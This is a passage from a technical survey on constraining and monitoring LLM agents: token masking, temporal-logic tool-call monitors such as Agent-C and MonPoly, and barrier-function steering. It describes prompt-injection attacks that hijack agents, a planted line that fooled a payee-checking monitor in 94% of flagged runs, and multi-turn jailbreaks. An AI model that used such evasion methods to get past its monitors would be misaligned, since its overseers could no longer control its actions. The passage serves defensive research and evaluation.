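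This is the same fault as in the refund program with the variable `dest`. "No violation yet" is true of `90`, but no next step can preserve it. The induction works with the stronger condition "a valid completion exists". A parser can decide that condition for regular expressions and for context-free grammars, which describe nested formats such as JSON, but a compiler mostly reports errors in the code it is given. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) describe translated programs in which an accepted statement makes a later line impossible to write correctly, so their system has to rewind past that statement.

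### Masking is not conditioning

One might expect a masked model to behave like the original model with its invalid outputs thrown away. Park and colleagues showed that it doesn't. If $P$ is the model's distribution, throwing away the invalid outputs means conditioning on validity:

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in L]}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,\mathbf{1}[y' \in L]}.$$

Masking instead makes a separate decision at each token:

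$$q(y_i \mid y_{<i}) = \frac{P(y_i \mid y_{<i})\,\mathbf{1}[y_{\le i} \in \mathrm{Pre}(L)]}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<i})\,\mathbf{1}[y_{<i}v \in \mathrm{Pre}(L)]}.$$

To sample from $Q$ one token at a time, the software must replace the indicator in the second formula with $c(y_{\le i})$, the probability that the model produces a valid output if it continues freely from $y_{\le i}$. Park and colleagues call this *expected future grammaticality*. A mask treats every $c$ above zero as one.

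For example, a customer has just reported that card 4417 is closed. The agent writes two tokens, an action and its argument. It chooses `refund` with probability 0.6 and `escalate`, which passes the case to a person, with probability 0.4. After `refund`, it writes 9052 with probability 0.9 and 4417 with probability 0.1. After `escalate`, it always writes the order number. The grammar forbids only card 9052.

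| Output | Model | Masked | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund 9052` | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| `refund 4417` | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| `escalate 1182` | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

Both tokens pass the mask at the first step, so the agent still chooses `refund` 60% of the time. The mask then removes the card it would most likely have picked. For the conditioned distribution, $c(\texttt{refund}) = 0.1$ and $c(\texttt{escalate}) = 1$, so the weights are $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ and $0.4 \times 1 = 0.40$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13 and 0.87. Masking and conditioning both prevent the agent from breaking the rule, but masking makes it send money to a closed card in 60% of runs, compared with 6% for the original model.

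Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. They asked a Mixtral model for a binary string ending in 1. Its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time without a grammar but only 30% with masking, because once the first digit was 0, the grammar allowed only 00000.

The simplest way to sample from $Q$ is to draw whole outputs until one is valid. This takes about two draws on average in the refund example, but it can take impractically many when the grammar is strict and the output is long. Computing $c$ exactly is no easier, because it requires summing over all continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, instead estimates $c$ from earlier samples. It starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes along each sampled path. After drawing `refund 4417` once, it would lower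 its estimate of $c(\texttt{refund})$ from 1 to 0.1 and choose `refund` 13% of the time from then on.

ASAp provably converges to $Q$, but this can be slow. On one program-writing problem it produced 1,588 correct programs in 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for masking. On another it produced 69, compared with 363 for masking. On some problems its distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it must discover each invalid continuation before excluding it, and the number of invalid continuations can grow exponentially with length.

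Özgü and colleagues avoid the repeated sampling by training a small model to predict $c$ from the parser's state and the candidate token. Training takes 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar and a few minutes. On 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, their logistic regression came closer to $Q$ than masking did on 12 and took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. For database queries, it was closer on three of four grammars. The method only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so a wrong prediction can't break the invariant. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself under the mask, with rewards for complete outputs, so that later restrictions can influence its early choices.

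### The cost to reasoning

A strict format can also prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why this limits the problems the model can solve. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential work per token. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a constant-depth circuit of threshold gates can reproduce that work, which puts it in the complexity class TC⁰. If the only valid outputs are "yes" and "no", the model must answer after one such step. Deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one given node to another is complete for the class NL, which complexity theorists widely believe to be larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no such model can solve this problem for graphs of every size when it must answer immediately.

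Some model of this kind can solve it when given room for intermediate steps, because each token can stand for one step of a Turing machine. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar $G$ to $R\,G$, where $R$ covers the reasoning and $G$ the final answer. Their system, CRANE, lets the model write without constraints until it produces an opening delimiter such as `<<`. CRANE then applies the mask until the closing delimiter and removes it afterward.

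CRANE was tested on word problems whose answers are symbolic expressions. The table gives the share of answers that were correct for three of the nine models, with the share that parsed in brackets.

| Model | Free reasoning, no mask | Mask throughout | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% (82%) | 29% (99%) | 38% (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21% (87%) | 13% (96%) | 31% (92%) |
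| QwQ-32B | 43% (87%) | 38% (91%) | 46% (88%) |

CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points across all nine models, and beat masking the whole output by 3 to 18. When translating English into first-order logic, three models scored 3 to 7 points higher with CRANE than with the whole output masked. The theorem covers only finite sets of valid outputs, but expressions and formulas can be any length, so it motivates these experiments without fully explaining their results. CRANE also weakens the guarantee, since the mask has no effect until the model writes the delimiter. This is acceptable for the refund agent if the payment system accepts only calls written inside the delimiters, because the reasoning then can't trigger a payment.

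In a 2026 study of six open-weight models, Lee and colleagues found that requesting a format in the prompt reduced accuracy more than adding a mask to enforce it. Average accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. The requested format usually made answers shorter, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. Letting the model answer freely and reformat in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

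Three newer closed models lost few or no points when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters can fail in this way, giving a wrong answer in a valid schema.

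Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that masking itself does no harm. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer and $Z_t$ the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. If $Y^*$ is valid, then

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ exceeds one. In the two-token example, `escalate 1182` stays at 0.40 and `refund 4417` rises from 0.06 to 0.60, so neither valid output becomes less likely. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' result. Masking never makes a valid output less likely than it was, but it can raise a bad one far more than a good one. The fall from 90% to 30% occurred because most of the strings that had satisfied the prompt didn't satisfy the grammar.

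The inequality holds for a fixed prompt and a fixed reasoning text, and it counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong. Lee and colleagues' models often reasoned inside the masked format, and the scoring tried to recover answers from malformed outputs, so a small loss from masking doesn't contradict the proof. Nguyen and colleagues themselves found that constraints on reasoning could help or hurt. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%. These results favour CRANE's arrangement, in which the model reasons freely and the mask covers only the part that other software will read.

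### What a mask can express

Masks suit rules about the form of a text, such as requiring balanced brackets, a number in a numeric field or a tool name from a fixed list. Nguyen and colleagues restricted answers to exactly four letters in one task and to whole numbers from 0 to 999 in another. Such restrictions brought gains of up to 17.4%, and did so more consistently than enforcing the format alone, because they rule out answers that can't be right.

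A mask can't distinguish a true statement from a false one of the same form unless the software writes the relevant facts into the grammar, as it did with card 4417. The software must then build the grammar after looking up the payment record, and the guarantee depends on that record. A mask can also ban a word, but the model may say the same thing in other words.

A mask is even less able to detect intent, because an agent can deliberately give a poor answer in perfect JSON. Some rules also concern several outputs together. Two identical calls to `refund` may each be valid but pay the customer twice, and a grammar for a single call can't detect this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does extend constrained generation to sequences of tool calls. A mask also doesn't control what happens after the text leaves the model. If the payment system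 redirects refunds from closed cards to the newest card on the account, a valid call naming 4417 still sends the money to 9052.

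## Temporal rules on tool calls

A grammar can keep a single call to `refund` well formed, but it doesn't show whether the agent checked the customer's identity. Rules about the order of calls need a language that can refer to earlier steps. The usual choice is *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Its past-time operators suit monitoring because a program can evaluate them at any step from the trace so far.

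### From a rule to a monitor

Suppose the shop adds a second rule: no refund unless the agent checked the customer's identity earlier. Let *refund* be true at a step where the agent calls the refund tool, and let *verified* be true at a step where an identity check succeeds. The rule is then

$$\Box(\mathit{refund} \Rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{verified}).$$

The box means "at every step", and the diamond means "at this step or some earlier one". A program can compute the diamond one step at a time, since

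$$\blacklozenge p \text{ holds at step } k \iff p \text{ holds at step } k,\ \text{ or }\ \blacklozenge p \text{ holds at step } k-1.$$

The monitor therefore needs only one bit, $b$, which starts at 0. At each step it sets $b$ to 1 if *verified* is true and otherwise leaves $b$ unchanged. It then reports a violation if *refund* is true while $b$ is 0. This bit is the kind of extra variable that Lamport had in mind.

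| Step | Event | $b$ | Monitor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks for £40 back on order 1182 | 0 | No violation |
| 2 | Agent calls `refund(1182, 4417, 40)` | 0 | Violation |
| 3 | `check_identity` fails because the postcode is wrong | 0 | No violation |
| 4 | `check_identity` succeeds | 1 | No violation |
| 5 | Agent calls `refund(1182, 4417, 40)` again | 1 | No violation |

Step 3 is there because the rule would be worthless if *verified* meant only that the agent had called the tool.

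An enforcement layer would block the call at step 2, but it isn't obvious what it should do at step 5. Read strictly, the formula became false at step 2 and can never become true again, so a layer that blocks whenever the formula is false would block every later refund. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) resolves this by separating attempts from effects. An audit monitor can record the attempt permanently, while a gate checks only whether the pending call is allowed given the effects that have happened, so it allows step 5. Resetting the monitor after each blocked call would be a poor substitute, because a reset can also erase the record of an approval or its withdrawal.

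Sometimes a check should lapse, for instance when a different person takes over the chat. The operator *since* expresses this rule. The formula $(\neg\mathit{handover})\ \mathcal{S}\ \mathit{verified}$ holds if a check succeeded at some point and no handover has happened after it. Its bit is 1 if *verified* is true now, or if the bit was 1 at the previous step and there is no handover now. Every past-time formula compiles the same way, with one bit per temporal operator, so the monitor's memory doesn't grow with the length of the run.

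### Data values and deadlines

The one-bit monitor has an obvious hole. A customer can prove her own identity and then ask for a refund on somebody else's order, and $b$ will be 1. Closing the hole takes variables:

$$\Box\,\forall o.\ \mathit{refund}(o) \Rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{verified}(\mathrm{owner}(o)).$$

In this first-order version, the monitor replaces the bit with a set of verified customers, and its memory grows with the number of customers in the trace. A metric version adds a time window by replacing $\blacklozenge$ with $\blacklozenge_{[0,30]}$. Each check is then valid for thirty minutes, and the monitor stores the time of each customer's latest check.

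*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic that has both features, along with MonPoly, an existing monitor for it. One of the paper's rules allows an agent to export data only if the user consented less than 24 hours before. MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one at 48 hours. The user then consented again, and MonPoly passed an export 10 hours later. The researchers wrote these logs themselves, so the test shows what the logic can express but doesn't measure how often agents break such rules. Speed isn't a concern, since MonPoly handled at least 52,000 events per second in about 14 MB of memory on a log of recorded attacks.

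### Agent-C, from rule to tool call

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, checks each tool call before it runs and has the model write another if the check fails. A developer writes the rules with five predicates: `Before`, `After`, `Seq`, `Forall` and `Exists`. Adapted from the rule that Kamath and colleagues give for reading order details, the shop's identity rule would look like this:

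```
Before(refund(order=o), True,
       f: check_identity(email=.*),
       output(f) == state(owner(o)))
```

An identity check must return the owner of order `o` before any refund on `o`. The term `output(f)` is the checking tool's result, and `state(...)` reads the shop's database through a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies, so neither value depends on the agent's account of events.

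Agent-C then translates the rule into first-order logic over positions in the trace:

$$\forall t.\ \mathrm{tool}_t = \texttt{refund} \Rightarrow \exists t' < t.\ \mathrm{tool}_{t'} = \texttt{check\_identity} \wedge \mathrm{output}_{t'} = \mathrm{owner}_t.$$

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace $\tau$, translates the trace as well, and gives both to the solver Z3. With $\Psi$ for the full set of rules, the question is whether

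$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

has a solution. The unknowns are the calls still to come, so a solution is a compliant way to finish the run. This is the condition "a valid completion exists" from token masking, applied to a sequence of calls. For the identity rule, nothing that happens later can repair a premature refund, so Z3 finds no solution and Agent-C rejects the call. An `After` rule, such as "after opening a file, close it", works differently. Z3 accepts the opening call because a closing call could still follow. If the model ends the conversation without closing the file, Agent-C can only mark the run as ended in error. It releases a call only when Z3 finds a solution, so a solver timeout blocks the call, whereas interwhen's formal model lets a run continue after "unknown".

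The last stage is generation. Agent-C has an open-weight model write the tool's name and then each argument under a grammar, checking the type of each argument as it appears. After the last argument, it checks the call with Z3. If the call fails this check, Agent-C deletes the tokens back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected choice. Providers of closed models don't expose all the token probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt these models again for a whole new call. If the retries run out, the model receives an error message and no tool runs.

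Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfied the rules before the call, it still satisfies them with the call added. This is the inductive step, and a second theorem extends the result to whole runs, except those that end in error. Both theorems assume that no other process changes the tools' data during the check, so neither applies if a staff member edits the order between the check and the payment.

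### What 100% conformance is relative to

The main tests used τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with *AgentSpec* (2025), a simpler rule language for agents, and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy. The table gives results for the ordinary retail tasks.

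| Agent | Followed the policy | Followed it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with *AgentSpec* | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

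With Agent-C, conformance reached 100% for all five models in both domains, and harm was 0% in the adversarial tasks. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden goal in 5 of the 17 retail attacks. Part of the gain in the right-hand column comes from its definition of success, which counts a run that breaks the policy as a failure even if the customer got what they asked for. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec scored higher than Agent-C, at 38.7% compared with 35.8%.

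Agent-C added moderate overhead. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without it, and peak memory rose from 67.7 to 69.7 GB. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks with deleting and resampling, compared with 36.5% with prompting again, and used about 40% fewer output tokens.

The two headline figures amount to one claim, because Kamath and colleagues define harm as breaking the policy *and* achieving the forbidden goal, so a run that conforms can't count as harmful. The theorem already guarantees something close to conformance. Conformance depends on the formal rules, the recorded calls and the database functions, and each of these can differ from what the shop wants.

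For example, the retail policy's exception for gift cards covers only existing cards on the customer's account. The rule that Kamath and colleagues published accepts the original payment method or any payment identifier that contains "gift_card". The payment tool may well reject a card that doesn't exist, but the rule doesn't require the card to belong to the customer.

A bigger gap is that the solver can't verify the customer's consent, which the policy requires before some changes. The researchers gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record that consent in the trace. But because the solver never receives the conversation, it can establish only that the agent called the tool before making the change.

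Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the policy document. Qwen3-8B got exactly the same retail scores with these rules as with the hand-written ones. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one policy and one model. In their review, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

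### What other monitors observe

*AgentSpec*, *RvLLM* (2025), *ProbGuard* (2025) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) present systems that read different parts of a run and respond in different ways.

| System | Observes | Rules | Who supplies them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Tool calls, results, database values | Ordering predicates | Developers or a language model | The model writes another call |
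| *AgentSpec* | Events such as a payment | Trigger, condition, enforcement | Users and organisations | Asks the user, or has the agent re-examine its step |
| *RvLLM* | The model's output | ESL, a small logical language | Domain experts | Reports a verdict |
| *ProbGuard* | Symbolic states of the run | Safety rules and a Markov chain | People write the rules; software learns the chain | Intervenes before a likely violation |
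| *CaMeLoT* | A plan written as code | Branching-time logic | Developers, or a language model filling in templates | Returns a counterexample for the model to fix |

An AgentSpec rule might respond to a payment by checking whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if it does, requiring the user to confirm. Kamath and colleagues found that AgentSpec failed to enforce restrictions on flight cancellations. But they wrote the AgentSpec rules for that comparison themselves, and Kekatos and colleagues note that someone determined could encode more in the language. The gap in scores therefore partly reflects how Kamath and colleagues used it.

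RvLLM is for rules that come from expert knowledge rather than a workflow. It uses forward chaining, applying "if A and B, then C" rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. The researchers tested it on three tasks, with rules tailored to each. They say its main weakness is the limited range of rules its language can express.

ProbGuard estimates how likely a violation is before any forbidden call exists. It maps a run to a small set of symbolic states and learns a Markov chain, which gives the probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from each state $s$ to each state $s'$. The probability $h(s)$ of ever reaching an unsafe state is 1 in unsafe states, 0 where they are out of reach, and elsewhere satisfies

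$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,h(s').$$

Suppose that after a customer reports a closed card, the recorded agent sends money to the wrong card 30% of the time, escalates the case 50% of the time, and asks another question 20% of the time, which leaves it in the same state. The probability $h$ of eventually reaching the violation then satisfies $h = 0.3 + 0.2h$, so $h = 0.375$. A monitor could step in as soon as the customer mentions the closed card, but it would also interrupt the 62.5% of runs that never reach the violation. The prediction depends on the chain's learned probabilities, which a new model or a new kind of attack can make wrong. In tests with household robots and simulated driving, this kind of monitoring improved safety while preserving task performance.

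CaMeLoT checks plans produced by CaMeL, a system in which a language model writes the whole plan as restricted Python code before anything runs. A model checker can explore every branch of that code, so CaMeLoT can also check liveness properties, such as "the agent resolves or escalates every ticket it opens". In a simulated security centre, it caught all seven plans that the researchers had made unsafe, while a per-call check on untrusted data caught one. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen mostly rules that a per-call check can't enforce. Some values don't exist until the plan runs, which limits what CaMeLoT can check. It could express only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools with side effects.

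### Replaying recorded attacks

Tests like Agent-C's use rules written for one shop or one airline. Kekatos and colleagues tested general-purpose rules on attacks that other researchers had recorded. They converted the recorded tool calls into events and ran them through MonPoly, without running any agent. The recordings came from AgentDojo, which contains runs where an instruction hidden in an email or web page is meant to hijack an agent, and STAC, which contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless until the last one. The five rules required earlier approval for deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and operating devices.

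| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains, at the harmful last step | 71.8% (347 of 483) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) |
| Ordinary AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 29.3% (36 of 123) |

Three other monitors flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the monitor evaluated the logic correctly, but temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. AgentDojo's runs contain one user message each, so the user cannot approve anything later, and the condition "money moved without approval" is met whenever money moves. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. On banking tasks, where ordinary users also want to move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

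A rule that uses data values did better. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The ordinary run pays a supplier who appears in the transaction history, while the attack run pays an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The final calls have the same form, so the researchers wrote a rule that flags transfers to any payee with no earlier record. Compared with flagging every unapproved transfer, this rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of ordinary banking runs, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, though the same refinement also removed alarms when the researchers pooled 700 runs from many models.

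An offline replay can't show what happens after a block. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, some rule fired before the final harmful call. But the recorded agent had no enforcement layer, and a live agent might try another way to reach the same goal after being blocked. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks safely and correctly. They kept finding new unsafe routes. Agent-C's results are much better, so this isn't inevitable, but a replay can't show which outcome a live agent would produce. It also can't measure how much a false alarm disrupts a task, since nobody reruns the interrupted task.

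The recordings also lack timestamps, so they can't be used to test deadlines. Missing approvals are easier to fix, since Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs they searched. But these runs contain no attacks. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would be a much fairer test of temporal rules.

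### Rules that need more than one logic

Some rules can't be written as first-order temporal formulas. Suppose a customer's record must never be able to reach a partner company's server, and the agent can open channels between servers as it works. A formula can describe a path of two channels, or of ten, but no single first-order formula covers paths of every length. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) therefore give such rules to a separate monitor that searches for a path in a graph.

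Their main example is an agent that arranges medical evacuations. It requests protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft across. The manifest's cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition, which a medically marked aircraft may not carry. Detecting the violation requires the map, the history of the marking and the meaning of the text. In simulations of three domains, the three monitors together stopped every attack with no false alarms, while any one or two of them missed a substantial share. The researchers designed the scenarios around these three kinds of information, so the results are better evidence for the design than for how well it would perform elsewhere.

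A temporal monitor can give a definite verdict, but a text classifier usually can't, so this framework has four verdicts: satisfied, violated, and a tentative version of each. The classifier can then report a tentative violation without forcing a refusal, and the operator decides whether that is enough to block.

Ferrando's design, AgenticRV, does not require a particular logic. Each monitor receives its own view of a shared stream of events, and the system converts each monitor's output into permit, reject, inconclusive or error. Operators can replace one monitor with another without changing the decisions, provided the converted outputs, priorities and timeouts stay the same. The system can block an operation only where the software can hold it before it takes effect. If an agent hands a task to a remote agent, a monitor may receive progress reports but be unable to stop the work.

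### From messages to facts

Temporal monitors depend on state extraction too, since some other program has to turn the run into events. Ferrando gives an exact condition for this mapping. Let $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$ be what the monitor receives from a trace $\tau$, and $b(\tau)$ the correct answer for the rule. A monitor can be right on every trace only if

$$\mathrm{obs}(\tau) = \mathrm{obs}(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau').$$

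The one-bit monitor fails this test for the rule about order owners. It records checks on two different customers both as *verified*, though only one of the checks permits the refund.

A mapping error can be as simple as a keyword matching the wrong word. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names and counted "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. "Slack" contains "ack", so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` were treated as approvals, which switched off the rules for the rest of the run. After they fixed this, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

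Timing can also go wrong without an error message. A single tool call may make several facts true at once, and if the software sends them to the monitor as separate moments, this changes the length of a time window. A window of "the last six events" also covers a longer period once a filter removes routine events, so the monitor can treat an old approval as recent.

Attackers can exploit the mapping too. For the rule about unknown payees, Kekatos and colleagues first counted a payee as known if the account number had appeared in a field labelled as a recipient or sender. They then added one line that labelled the attacker's account this way to text the agent had read. This reversed the verdict in 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. A similar line did the same in 99% of the flagged runs with email recipients. An improved rule accepts an account only from the response to a lookup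 that the agent issued, and the planted lines had no effect on it. Detection and false alarms were the same under both rules on ordinary traces, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the improved rule.

These errors come from ordinary code, which people can inspect and correct. When a rule is about what somebody meant, a language model or another classifier has to supply the facts, and errors are harder to find. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors conversations for attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions over several messages. Its formulas use propositions about the user's message, the reply and the history, including whether an aim from earlier in the conversation is still active. Checking a formula against those propositions is exact, but deciding whether an aim is still active requires interpretation.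 SpecGuard lists the turns and propositions behind each match so that a person can check that interpretation.

Temporal operators can make such errors worse. Suppose a classifier reads each message and wrongly reports *verified* 0.5% of the time, independently. One mistake sets the bit $b$ to 1, and it stays there for the rest of the run. After 100 messages, the chance that this has happened is

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

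From then on, the monitor permits every refund. The opposite mistake does far less damage because the agent can repeat the check. An error rate that seems low for a single message may therefore be much too high for a rule containing "at some earlier step".

The shop can avoid the problem for identity checks by taking *verified* from the tool's result, as Agent-C does. Consent is harder to handle, because the customer normally gives it in words and `action_confirmed` records only the agent's interpretation of those words. A confirmation button in the chat window would help, because the event would then come from the customer's click and the agent could not produce it.

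## Barrier functions on hidden states

A confirmation button records a customer's agreement to a charge, but no comparable event marks the moment when a reply turns abusive or begins to explain how to make a weapon. Rules against such replies concern what the text means, so a verifier needs a learned score that estimates how close the text is to breaking them. A *control barrier function*, which is non-negative on the safe set, turns this score into a limit on the next step by restricting how fast the state may approach the set's edge. Control engineers use these functions to keep cars and robots from hitting things, and since 2024 researchers have tried them on the text and hidden states of language models.

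### The barrier condition

Let $h$ now stand for a hidden state and $b$ for the function that defines the safe set, $\mathcal{C} = \{h : b(h) \ge 0\}$. Suppose the state moves according to

$$\dot h = f(h) + g(h)\,u,$$

where $f$ is its motion without any intervention, $u$ is the controller's input, and $g$ describes how that input acts on the state. The chain rule gives $\dot b = \nabla b(h)^\top (f(h) + g(h)u)$. The barrier condition is

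$$\dot b \;\ge\; -\alpha\, b(h), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

and $b$ is a control barrier function if some $u$ satisfies this condition in every state.

The proof that the state stays inside takes one line. Under the condition,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} b\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot b + \alpha b\right) \ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

If $b$ starts at or above zero, the barrier condition keeps it from becoming negative. Nagumo's condition restricts the motion only at the edge, where $b = 0$. The barrier condition implies Nagumo's condition there and also limits how fast $b$ can approach zero, which gives a controller time to act.

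The inequality also applies to a state that starts outside the set. If $b(0)$ is negative, the violation shrinks at least exponentially, though it may never reach zero. A larger $\alpha$ allows $b$ to fall faster inside the set but requires it to rise faster outside. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, $b$ may fall by up to 0.2 per unit of time when $b = 0.4$, and must rise by at least 0.2 per unit of time when $b = -0.4$.

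Many inputs may satisfy the condition, and a safety filter picks the one closest to what the system was going to do anyway. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, gives the standard form, a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(h)^\top \big(f(h) + g(h)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, b(h).$$

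Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the input without the filter. If the controller can move the state directly, so that $\dot h = u$, the solution is

$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ -\alpha b(h) - \nabla b(h)^\top u_{\text{nom}}\big)}{\|\nabla b(h)\|^2}\,\nabla b(h).$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed motion falls short of the condition. If it is zero, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough motion to meet the condition, in the direction where $b$ rises fastest.

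### Scoring the text

Text grows in steps, so the condition needs a discrete form. For a text $x_k$ after $k$ tokens, it becomes

$$b(x_{k+1}) \;\ge\; (1 - \alpha)\, b(x_k), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) used this condition in *CBF-LLM* to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 write only positive text. Their score came from RoBERTa, a smaller language model that other researchers had trained to label text as negative, neutral or positive. They defined $b$ as the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The filter goes through candidate tokens in order of probability. It appends each one to the text, scores the result and keeps the token if the condition holds, stopping when it has enough tokens to draw from.

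This is token masking with a learned score in place of a grammar. If the text currently scores 0.5, $\alpha = 0.3$ keeps tokens that leave the score at 0.35 or more, and $\alpha = 0.8$ keeps those that leave it at 0.1 or more. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter blocks only tokens that would take the score below zero, which Miyaoka and Inoue call a blacklist. They report that barrier control achieved the goal with fewer interventions, plausibly because approaching zero gradually keeps the text away from places where most continuations would break the rule.

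As with an inexact mask, the filter can reach a point where no token is allowed. The safety theorem holds only if at least one token satisfies the condition at every step, and training a sentiment classifier doesn't ensure that. A neutral opening also scores below zero, so an ordinary prompt may start outside the safe set.

The filter also takes a lot of computation because it runs the classifier for every candidate token. But it works as an add-on that leaves the model's weights unchanged, an advantage Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) stress again in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*. A later system, *RBCBF*, combines barrier control with a return to an earlier point in the text.

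### BarrierSteer

Reading the hidden state avoids the repeated scoring because the model computes that state anyway. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which learns barriers on the hidden states at layer 20 and edits those states while the model generates text.

The training data come from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers used nine kinds of *jailbreak* (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) to elicit responses on 320 harmful behaviours. A separate classifier marked each response safe or unsafe, and every token's hidden state received the label of its response, giving about 2.75 million labelled states per model. The labels are crude, since an unsafe response may open with a harmless sentence whose tokens all count as unsafe. Tran and colleagues defend this labelling on the grounds that each hidden state reflects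 the request and the text so far as well as the current token.

They train several barriers $b_1, \dots, b_K$ together, each a small neural network, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{h\ \text{safe}}\ \sum_{k} \max\big(0, -b_k(h)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{h\ \text{unsafe}} \max\Big(0,\ \min_k b_k(h) + m\Big).$$

The first sum penalises a barrier for being negative on a safe state. The second adds a penalty for an unsafe state when every barrier is above $-m$. Four barriers for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 have 23.6 million parameters in total. Extracting the states takes up to an hour, and training the barriers then takes minutes.

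During generation, the software evaluates the barriers on each new state $h_t$. If all are non-negative, it leaves the state alone. Otherwise it treats the difference from the previous token's state, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, as the proposed motion and solves

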